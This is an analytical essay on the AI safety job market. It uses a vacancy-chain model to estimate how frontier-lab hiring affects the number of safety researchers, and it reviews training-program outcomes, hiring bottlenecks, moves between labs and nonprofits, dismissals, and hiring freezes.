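The sociologist Harrison White developed the theory of vacancy chains in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), which follows vacancies instead of people. A vacancy moves from one employer to the next until one of them hires an outsider or gives up the post. Researchers have since found such chains in housing markets and among hermit crabs, where a crab that moves into a bigger shell leaves its old one to a smaller crab.

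White used Markov models, in which the chance of each step depends only on where the vacancy is now. In a very simple version, let s be the chance that an employer fills a safety post with someone who already holds one, and r the chance that this person's old employer refills the post she left.

Start with one new lab post, and assume the lab fills it. That is one hire. With probability s the new hire leaves a safety post behind, and with probability r her old employer refills it, so the expected number of second-round hires is sr. Each of those can set off another round in the same way, which gives (sr)² third-round hires, and so on. The expected total is a geometric series:

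1 + sr + (sr)² + (sr)³ + … = 1/(1 − sr)

A share 1 − s of these hires are newcomers, so each new lab post brings in on average

(1 − s)/(1 − sr)

newcomers. Every chain ends with either a newcomer or an empty post. The expected number of posts left empty is therefore one minus the number of newcomers, or s(1 − r)/(1 − sr).

Suppose s = 0.6 and r = 0.5. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the labs create 100 posts, they fill them with 40 newcomers and 60 people from other safety posts. The old employers of those 60 refill 30 of the posts, using 12 newcomers and 18 people from other safety posts. The employers of those 18 refill nine, and so on. When the refilling stops, employers have made 143 hires, 57 newcomers have entered the field, and 43 posts outside the original 100 are empty.

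The table keeps s at 0.6 and changes r. The figures are for every 100 new lab posts.

| Chance that the old employer refills the post (r) | Hires across the market | Newcomers | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 118 | 47 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 182 | 73 | 27 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 0 |

If old employers always refill, 100 lab posts add 100 people to the field even when labs take most of their staff from nonprofits, though the chains of vacancies are longer. If old employers never refill, the field gains only the newcomers the labs hire directly. People who complain about lab hiring usually talk about the share of hires who come from other safety employers (s), but the rate at which those employers refill the posts (r) matters at least as much.

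The model also shows why a busy job board is a poor sign of growth. In the middle row, people leave 86 safety posts to take other ones. If their employers advertise all 86, including the 43 they never fill, the labs' 100 posts lead to 186 advertisements but add only 57 people to the field. The number of hires alone is not a reliable measure of growth either. Employers make 182 hires both in the row where r is 0.75 and in a market where s is 0.9 and r is 0.5, but the first market gains 73 newcomers and the second gains 18. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* uses advertisements to work out what the labs plan to build and sell, which they are better suited to than measuring growth.

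### What the model leaves out

The model tracks the number of people but not their skills. If a nonprofit loses a researcher with ten years' experience and replaces her with a new graduate, the model shows no loss. The graduate also needs training, probably from one of the senior colleagues who are already short of time.

The model also leaves out pay and treats r as fixed. If labs bid up salaries, the money that funded a departed researcher may not be enough to hire a replacement, so r could fall as labs hire more.

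Refilling a post also takes time. If every refill in the middle row takes six months, 40 newcomers start at once, 12 start after six months and about four start after a year. The field gets 46 person-years of extra work in the first year, although it will eventually have 57 more people.

Some of the newcomers might have entered the field even if no lab had hired them. For example, a physicist whom METR was about to hire counts as a gain in the model if a lab hires her first.

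The model also assumes that a post exists apart from the person in it. *No Vacancies?* (2016) argues that this assumption comes from traditional bureaucracies and no longer describes how staff move within many firms. The assumption also fits AI safety badly, because labs can turn their own engineers into safety staff without any safety employer losing anyone, and because some research jobs are built around one person. Carlsmith's old employer could hire another researcher without really refilling his post, and Bowman's university group didn't outlast his departure.

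### Who the labs hire

No lab appears to publish the previous employers of its safety staff, but figures for Anthropic give a rough estimate of s. Its fellowship has probably supplied about 70 full-time safety staff, most of them presumably newcomers. Barnes lists 30 experienced safety people there, or about 60 with the less certain cases. If these two groups were all of Anthropic's safety hires, s would be between 0.30 and 0.46.

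That guess could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic has also hired physicists and software engineers who never did a fellowship, which would lower s. Barnes left out people who had worked on safety for only a year or so, and counting them would raise s. But if s is in that range, lab hiring adds many people to the field even on pessimistic assumptions. Every 100 posts bring in 70 to 82 newcomers if r is 0.5, and at least 54 if r is zero.

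Many of the people who do move come from another lab. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes safety-minded researchers leaving OpenAI mostly for Anthropic or new ventures, and most of the people on Barnes's list had worked on safety at a rival lab. The lab they leave can afford to replace them, but it may do so by hiring from a nonprofit.

Nonprofits can have a very different s from labs. Barnes's strict count of experienced hires at METR implies an s of 0.1 or less, while her critic's looser count implies one near 0.5. With r still at 0.5, if labs had an s of 0.6 but every other employer had an s of 0.1, 100 lab posts would bring in 68 newcomers instead of 57.

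Whether a lab hire adds someone to the field probably depends most on seniority. A lab can hire a talented physicist as a junior researcher, but if it wants someone who has already run a safety research team, it has to hire her from another safety employer. For posts like that, s could easily be 0.9, and the field would then gain only 18 newcomers per 100 posts if old employers refilled half of their vacancies. Labs could therefore be adding many junior people to the field while mostly moving senior ones between employers.

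Of the 69 open roles in the *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. Many of the employers would presumably accept experience from outside AI safety, so a senior post doesn't always go to an existing safety worker.

### Where training programs send people

Training programs supply many of the newcomers who could fill junior posts. MATS has trained 446 fellows over four years and says about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security. Around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, which adds employers.

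Alumni of other programs may stay in the field at about the same rate. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. Most of those worked at nonprofits. This suggests that people commonly take their first safety job at a nonprofit and move to a lab later. If so, the field could grow even if labs had a high s, because nonprofits would keep replacing the people they lost with newcomers.

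Clay warned that the 80% is a rough indication. He used AI tools and his own quick judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He also found the fellows through LinkedIn, where someone who tried AI safety and went back to banking might not mention the fellowship.

People can also work in AI safety without being employed there. MATS followed up with 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension of its early 2024 program. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on safety, but only 6%, or about two people, were at technical safety organizations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs, and 17% had found no employment by December 2024. This was one small group in an earlier market, but it shows how a program can keep most of its graduates in the field while employers hire few of them.

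The number of graduates supports the same conclusion. More than 2,000 people were due to finish research fellowships in 2026. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, well above McAleese's count. If the field had 4,000 and grew at the 21% a year that McAleese fitted to his figures for technical work, it would gain 840 posts in a year. Growth may be faster now, and employers also need to replace people who leave, but they probably could not hire most of that year's fellows.

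In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship instead, and 12.4% had already done one. Adding up the graduates of every program therefore counts some people twice. But the low share with an earlier fellowship suggests that these programs mostly recruit from outside the usual training route, as would be expected if they bring new people into the field.

A few graduates end up making AI more capable. Clay estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni said they were working on capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which an AI learns from huge amounts of text. When a lab hires a safety researcher from a nonprofit for capabilities work, she leaves a vacancy without filling a new safety post, which is a worse outcome than any in the model.

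None of these figures measures s directly, because they describe where trainees went and s depends on where lab staff came from. Given these figures, though, the former employers of lab hires are unlikely to leave junior posts empty for lack of applicants.

### Many applicants and empty posts

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to get into AI safety and to seven organization leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government and technology. Employers were receiving hundreds of applications for a single post, including 670 for one special projects role, yet some posts stayed open for months.

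Most of the professionals had come forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so the group probably contains more frustrated people than a random sample would. But employers gave similar accounts, and Kidd says MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its own operations jobs.

Employers can receive many applications and still find few suitable people. Suppose ten employers have one post each, and 1,000 job seekers each apply to five of them. Each employer gets 500 applications on average. If only eight of the 1,000 can run a research project without supervision, and every employer requires that, at least two posts stay empty while 992 people are turned down. The employers face a real shortage, and the rejected applicants are also right that the field has no room for them.

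MATS Research found much the same mechanism in its interviews. An employer with too few senior people can't train juniors, so it hires only those who can already work independently. It also can't risk a bad hire, so it relies on people who have worked with the candidate before. Interviewees valued a recommendation from a trusted safety researcher above credentials, interviews and even publications. The people most likely to have such a recommendation already work on safety, so this caution raises s.

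Kidd heard the same thing from hiring managers, who said they had money and a clear need but applicants fell short of their standards. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026, he said the most sought-after people were those who could soon manage others. He said Anthropic's alignment science group was tripling in size every year and one manager there had 18 direct reports. When a team triples in a year, two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year, and few of them will be ready to train anyone.

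Employers probably also reject people who could do the job. One interviewee in the 2026 study estimated that each application gets 30 seconds, and another estimate was about five minutes. At those rates, reading 670 applications would take about six to 56 hours. Even five minutes is little time to judge how useful 15 years in public health or product management might be to a safety organization. Some employers admitted that they found outside credentials hard to interpret.

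A fellowship helps partly by solving this problem for employers. In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, but 30 said it had strengthened their resumes and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The survey had only 123 respondents, who were self-selected. MATS can't certify many people, though. It made around 120 offers for its summer 2026 program, which had about 2,200 applicants.

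Employers have some reason to be careful. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations resumes did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But the process can become excessive. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some of the professionals also described employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

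SaferAI's *Building a high talent density organization* argues that an employer who advertises and waits for applications will probably miss the best candidates, and recommends asking current staff whom they know. 80,000 Hours says that about half the people hired through its searches had never been in its candidate database. Searching through staff networks may find better people, but unless those networks reach outside the field, it will also mean hiring more people who already have safety jobs.

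Meanwhile, some good applicants give up. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* pointed out that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants will turn away some who are about as capable as the person it hires, and that some of them will eventually need to take a job in another field. Seven of the 18 professionals in the interview study could no longer justify the effort.

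The effect of lab hiring on the field depends partly on why vacated posts stay empty. If a nonprofit can't replace a senior researcher who left for a lab because nobody else has her skills, the field has lost expertise it can't quickly recover. If the nonprofit has rejected several people who could have done the work, much of the loss comes from its own hiring process. Both happen. Qualified research leads do seem scarce, but the number of qualified people turned away from operations and junior research posts makes claims of a similar shortage there less convincing. Faster hiring for those posts could raise r without any change at the labs.

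### How often employers refill posts

*Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2020) reports that employers in the general labor market class 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit. This figure differs from r, which is a share of departures rather than vacancies. In the simple model, replacement hires make up a fraction sr of all hires, so 56% would imply that sr is 0.56. That is compatible with an s of 0.6 and an r of 0.93, which would mean 91 newcomers per 100 lab posts, but equally with an s of 0.9 and an r of 0.62, which would mean 23.

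The general market also includes many employers that don't want to refill jobs when people leave. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Propagation of Vacancy Chains and Their Impact on Labor Market Dynamics* summarizes a model in which some firms expand while others shrink by leaving jobs vacant. A nonprofit that has lost a grant may do the same when a researcher leaves for a lab. Her departure may save it from having to lay someone off, in which case the field loses very little from the lab's offer.

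Independent safety organizations that are growing clearly do replace people who leave. Kidd said that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling every year, and METR has grown too despite its shortage of staff. But departures can still slow their growth. Suppose a nonprofit can find and train only ten good people a year. If nobody leaves, it grows by ten. If labs hire three of its researchers, it may refill all three posts but grow by only seven. Anyone calculating r from its records would get 1, even though each departure left it one person smaller than it would otherwise have been.

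The best public data on timing come from Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI evaluation, alignment and related work. He measured how long 500 posts stayed on employers' own sites. The median was 41 days for alignment and interpretability, 47 for evaluations and 52 for red-teaming and safeguards. Across all kinds of work on the board, a quarter were still up after 110 days, so some posts do stay open for months, but that isn't typical.

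These times are probably too short to use as refill times. Hannay counted only posts that had already closed, which leaves out those employers are still struggling to fill. A post can also close because the employer gave up on filling it. The times are measured from when the advertisement appears, which may be weeks after the last person left, and they end before the new hire has served out their notice at their old job.

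### Records that would settle it

Measuring s requires knowing the previous employer and job of everyone a lab has hired into a safety post. Labs have this information in their personnel files. Outsiders could get part of it from online career profiles. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) used such profiles to track AI workers in general, searching job descriptions for AI-related terms and recording each move between consecutive jobs at different parent companies.

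The same method would work less well for safety. Many lab employees have vague titles such as "member of technical staff", which could cover anything from interpretability to pretraining. Counting only moves between parent companies would also miss Google engineers who transfer to safety work inside Google.

To estimate r, independent organizations would have to list everyone who left, where they went, when a replacement started, and whether the replacement already worked in safety. Records of 100 departures would be enough to estimate r to within about ten percentage points. If s were 0.6 and the estimate of r were 0.5, the number of newcomers per 100 lab posts would be between about 53 and 63, which is precise enough to settle most of the argument about numbers.

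The organizations should also report how many people they would have hired if nobody had left. Otherwise, a nonprofit that uses all its hiring capacity to replace people who left would appear unharmed by the labs' hiring. They should report senior and junior posts separately, since an r of 0.5 could mean that they refill every junior post and no senior ones.

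## Where people go when they leave a lab safety team

Of the people who left lab safety teams and whose next jobs are public, many went to rival labs rather than nonprofits. A few joined independent organizations or founded their own, as Beth Barnes did with METR.

There is little evidence for the hopeful view that members of closed teams spread across the field and help it grow. The best-known former members mostly quit before their teams closed, and nobody appears to have published a count of where the others went.

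### Moves to rival labs

When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, OpenAI lost a senior researcher and closed the team he had led. Anthropic hired him and started a new team, which then had posts to fill. No nonprofit or university gained a researcher from his move, and some may have lost candidates to the new team.

Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress. Nonprofits could hardly have competed for her even at the same pay, because they have no chatbot that millions of people confide in.

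Some people change labs and continue the same research. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he would keep studying how attackers can make AI models misbehave. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic by July 2026, when one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives was about to leave.

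Labs try hard to stop such moves. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) relayed reports that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to keep staff from joining a startup founded by Ilya Sutskever. Google DeepMind was reportedly using noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, on full pay. A nonprofit presumably doesn't count as a rival, so the noncompetes might help it recruit someone who doesn't want to sit idle for a year, though it can't match a $20 million counteroffer.

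### SignalFire's figures on movement between labs

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the best-known figures on these moves in 2025. Nolan reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

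These figures cover engineers in general, so they may not hold for safety staff. OpenAI was about 1.8 times Anthropic's size in November 2024, so if people at both companies had been equally likely to switch, about 1.8 would have gone to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. If SignalFire didn't correct for size, an OpenAI employee was still about 4.5 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee.

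The retention figures probably also overstate how well Anthropic keeps its staff, because it was growing so fast that many recent hires had not been there long enough to want to leave.

Zeki Data's 2026 analysis suggests that the pattern has changed a little, with both OpenAI and Anthropic gaining people. The most famous moves of June 2026 fit that. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in a deal worth more than $2 billion, left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A day later, The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported Jumper's move. Neither man is a safety researcher, and two moves don't establish a trend, but there is no sign that Google DeepMind has stopped losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic.

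### Moves to independent organizations

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. He has access to fewer secrets there and presumably gave up future equity.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, believes that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety. He thinks that just holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. He sees a lack of political will and of legal cover, because companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. He doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing. He argues that a lab could currently lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

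Benton therefore wants to show that independent checks on labs are possible. He also wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as incidents, and let outsiders verify that their safety frameworks meet a minimum standard. A better job at another lab would not have satisfied him, because his complaint is about what people outside the labs can see.

Benton's arrival matters more to METR than one hire usually would. By Barnes's strict count, only two or three people at METR had previously held full-time technical safety jobs, so he increases that group by a third to a half. Anthropic can probably replace him, and if its replacement hires resemble the rest of its safety staff, his successor is more likely than not to be new to the field. METR would then gain a researcher without any other safety employer losing one. A newcomer is less likely if Anthropic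 wants someone equally experienced.

Benton knows how a lab's safety team works from the inside, which few outside evaluators do. METR's readers may wonder whether a former Anthropic employee can assess Anthropic fairly, but his article gives no sign that he will be lenient. In it, he wrote that the company had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

Josh Engels of Google DeepMind may also have moved to METR in September 2026, but his case is less certain. An undated profile, MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, still lists him on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, where he works on stress-testing alignment. If he did move, METR has gained two experienced people from two labs in about a month, after years of struggling to hire any.

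Benton's move, like Jade Leung's and Geoffrey Irving's moves to the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that independent organizations can recruit experienced lab staff who particularly want to do public or independent work, though it is harder to say how many such people there are.

### Organizations that leavers founded

| Organization | Founder and former lab | Started | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
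| Anthropic | Dario Amodei and others, OpenAI | 2021 | About 950 in November 2024, in all roles |
| METR | Beth Barnes, OpenAI | 2022 | 35 in August 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | About 20 in early 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | By April 2025 | A handful in 2025 |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | January 2026 | Sought funding for 14 at its launch |

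Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after OpenAI announced his departure. It is a company that intends to build AI smarter than people, not an independent safety organization, despite its name. It competes with the labs for the same researchers, and it is another well-funded competitor for METR when hiring.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop. It became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The organization has created few jobs because it is so small, and technical nonprofits find some other staff harder to recruit than forecasters.

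Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, about 15 months after he left OpenAI. It will compete with METR for some of the same scarce people. But if it persuades lawmakers to require audits, auditors will have to fill far more new jobs than AVERI itself has.

A single founder can create many safety jobs. If one in 20 people who leave a lab starts an organization that grows to METR's size, the 20 departures create an average of 1.75 safety jobs each, even if the other 19 people retire. By Barnes's count, METR took few researchers from other technical teams. But some of its donors would otherwise have funded other safety work, and the jobs lost that way should be subtracted from the total.

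People who leave lab safety teams also start companies that have little to do with safety. Lilian Weng, who had run safety work at OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, assembled about 60 people for the startup, including 20 from OpenAI who joined before she announced it, according to sources cited by Nolan. Weng's move did not increase the number of senior safety researchers nonprofits could hire.

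### People who leave the field

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than Benton's. His post announcing it had more than 115 million views within days, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). But Coxon had not held a safety post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

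Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else with it. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to compromise on it.

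In that interview he explained why he had left but didn't mention a new job. Whatever he does next, his resignation shouldn't be counted as a departure from a safety team, because he didn't work on one. If he goes into safety work now, the field will gain a newcomer who knows how labs train their models.

Worry about AI doesn't make most lab employees resign. Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Nolan also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at several labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. If even 5% of them had left for independent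 safety organizations, those organizations would have gained 65 people, almost twice METR's staff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment until OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, later founded an investment fund. Others have probably left the field for less conspicuous jobs. Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left safety work but stayed at OpenAI. The same moves by junior researchers would probably not have been reported.

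### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, but did not say what the information was.

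Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all close to OpenAI's safety investigations or its dealings with outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's separate investigation, and Wang was a program manager.

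They gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never removed it, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

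On October 8 the three published a joint letter denying that they had told The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model or done anything wrong in their contacts with METR. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

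The differing accounts fit OpenAI's claim that there were several violations, but without details outsiders can't tell who is right or whether the violations deserved dismissal. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he said it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported his comments in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

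The dismissals in principle put three experienced people on the job market at once, though early coverage did not mention new jobs for any of them. METR would be a natural place for Korbak, but it needs OpenAI's consent to access the company's models and systems. Hiring him could make that relationship awkward, because OpenAI had just fired him, by his account over his contacts with METR.

The three worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. Either outcome could hurt METR more than hiring all three would help it. Lab staff who become afraid to talk to outside groups will also get to know fewer people there, and safety employers rely heavily on personal recommendations when hiring. So the firings may have reduced later moves from OpenAI to nonprofits, even though they made three people available immediately.

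### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, and the news came out within days of the dismissals. The two events appear to be separate. TechCrunch reported no connection between them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson explained his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3. OpenAI releases its products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted frontier labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, and he thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI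 replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later, Robinson repeated his criticism of the company's culture in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Hardly anyone outside a lab has that experience. An auditor or regulator deciding whether a company's safety report leaves out something important would learn a lot from someone who used to write such reports. None of this coverage mentions a new employer. If he only writes and gives interviews, he may influence policy, but no independent organization will gain a staff member.

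Robinson, who has left OpenAI, wrote that after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. That is mostly because the company has grown so fast, but it also means few people there can remember how earlier safety teams worked.

爱范儿 relayed a suggestion that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Share sales also affect the job market, because a researcher who has sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to work for a nonprofit or without an employer. High pay at labs makes it harder for nonprofits to recruit people at the start of their careers, but may make it easier to recruit them ten years later.

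Coxon is a partial exception. Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before their equity vests, and he told Mills that he had left after four, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. A nonprofit that evaluates labs would want to know about holdings like these before hiring someone.

### Whether dissolved teams seed the field

Team closures don't explain the departures in the well-known cases. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness only after their leaders had left. Kokotajlo resigned the month before Superalignment ended, Barnes had left two years earlier, and Benton left a team that still exists.

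Closing a team could still push out its less famous members later. Anyone who joined to work on controlling superintelligence and ended up improving a coding product would have good reason to look for another job. Many would probably look first at Anthropic, where Leike was building a similar team and the pay was at least as good as at any nonprofit.

Barnes's counts of experienced staff are the closest thing to a measurement of where leavers go. She counted 21 people who joined Anthropic from safety work at rival labs and at most three at METR who came from any technical safety job, a ratio of at least seven to one. Some of the 21 joined when Anthropic was founded, though. METR is also only one of dozens of independent organizations, so the ratio for all of them combined must be lower. The counts also predate Benton's move.

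Stories about individuals give a much rosier picture, because people who leave to do something admirable tend to announce it. Suppose a lab dissolves a team of 25, and ten of them leave the lab over the next two years. Six announce their departures, and four of those six join or found independent organizations. The four who make no announcement go to rival labs and banks. Someone who reads only the announcements will conclude that two-thirds of leavers go to independent organizations, when the true figure is 40% of leavers and 16% of the original team.

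Following every member of one dissolved team would settle the question. Superalignment is the obvious choice, because it had about 25 members when it closed and most of them have had time to decide what to do next. A researcher could start with the names on the team's published papers, add people from online career profiles, and ask former members to fill in the gaps. She would then record each person's employer and main work six months, one year and two years after May 2024. She would need to track people who stayed at OpenAI as carefully as those who left, since a move from safety to product research is also a loss to the field.

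She would also need a comparison group, because people regularly leave OpenAI anyway. If SignalFire's retention rate of 67% applied to the team, about eight of the 25 would have left within roughly two years even without the closure. Finding that 12 had left would be weak evidence, since a team this small could easily lose that many by chance. She could enlarge the sample by adding the members of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and compare them all with OpenAI safety staff whose teams survived. If a much larger share of people from the closed teams than from the surviving ones had moved to nonprofits, universities or government institutes, that would support the optimists.

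OpenAI could look up everyone who stayed in an afternoon, and former members could supply the rest.

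## Whether lab demand for safety staff lasts: freezes, slowdowns and changed priorities

There appears to be no public report of a frontier lab freezing safety hiring specifically, but a freeze could easily be missed because labs can cap a team's headcount without announcing it. Labs have publicly paused or slowed hiring in general, and some have changed what they want their safety staff to do.

### How a freeze works

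A lab that wants to spend less on staff usually stops creating posts first, because nobody has to lose a job or cover for a missing colleague. If that doesn't save enough, it also stops replacing people who leave. For example, a lab that has 100 safety staff, wants 130 in a year and expects 15 to leave would need to hire 45 people. If it stopped creating posts, it would hire only the 15 replacements, and if it stopped replacing leavers too, it would hire nobody.

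| Policy | Hires during the year | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as planned | 45 | 130 |
| No new posts | 15 | 100 |
| No new posts and no replacements | 0 | 85 |

If the lab stops growing the team and only replaces people who leave, it cuts its hiring by two-thirds while the team stays the same size. Applicants therefore feel a freeze well before it shows up in headcount. The drop is steepest in the teams that were growing fastest. A team of 30 that plans to triple in a year and loses five people needs 65 hires, but only five if it stops growing.

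The people who would have filled those posts apply elsewhere. That helps a nonprofit looking for researchers who can code, but not a policy institute, and even the nonprofit can take only as many juniors as its senior staff can supervise. It may gain more because a frozen lab stops making offers to the nonprofit's senior researchers. But lab employees are less likely to resign when jobs are scarce, so fewer experienced people leave labs for nonprofits. A freeze could come at a bad time for trainees, because OpenAI's first safety fellows finish on February 5, 2027, and will be competing with many of the 2,000 or more people who were due to finish other fellowships in 2026.

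A company-wide hiring freeze reveals little about how much a lab values safety, but a lab that stops hiring for safety while still hiring product engineers has made a decision about safety. The two kinds of freeze can look alike from outside because managers grant exceptions to most freezes. If a company-wide freeze exempts people who train models but not people who test them, the lab has in effect frozen safety hiring.

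### Meta's pause and job cuts

Meta froze hiring of AI researchers in August 2025, after months of spending heavily on famous hires, according to Semafor's *Meta freezes hiring for AI teams* (2025). The freeze applied to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division. It blocked both outside hires and internal transfers unless the division's head, Alexandr Wang, personally approved them, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. Meta called the pause temporary and linked it to 2026 budget planning, in a memo seen by The Verge and quoted in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

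The ban on transfers would matter most to a safety team, because labs fill many safeguards jobs with their own engineers. A freeze on outside hiring alone would still allow that.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the same division but spared TBD Lab, a new group that included many of the expensive recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

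It isn't clear whether either step affected any safety staff. McAleese listed only five FTEs at Meta in 2025, less than 1% of his count of the technical field, so other employers would hardly have noticed even if Meta had dismissed them all. Some of the 600 people may have had skills a safety team could use, but nobody seems to have tracked where they went.

### OpenAI's plan to slow down

Early in 2026, Sam Altman said at a livestreamed event that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down" its hiring. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, blamed financial pressure and noted that Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT the month before. IT Brief UK reported Altman's own explanation, that smaller teams would get more done with AI tools. He also said OpenAI had not frozen hiring, according to dev.ua's *Sam Altman said OpenAI plans to "dramatically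 slow" its hiring pace*.

The plan doesn't seem to have lasted, since by March OpenAI reportedly wanted to nearly double its headcount that year. The plan didn't stop safety recruitment either. OpenAI hired a head of preparedness early in the year and announced its Safety Fellowship in April. An applicant who ruled out OpenAI because of Altman's remark would have done so too soon.

### New work for the same team

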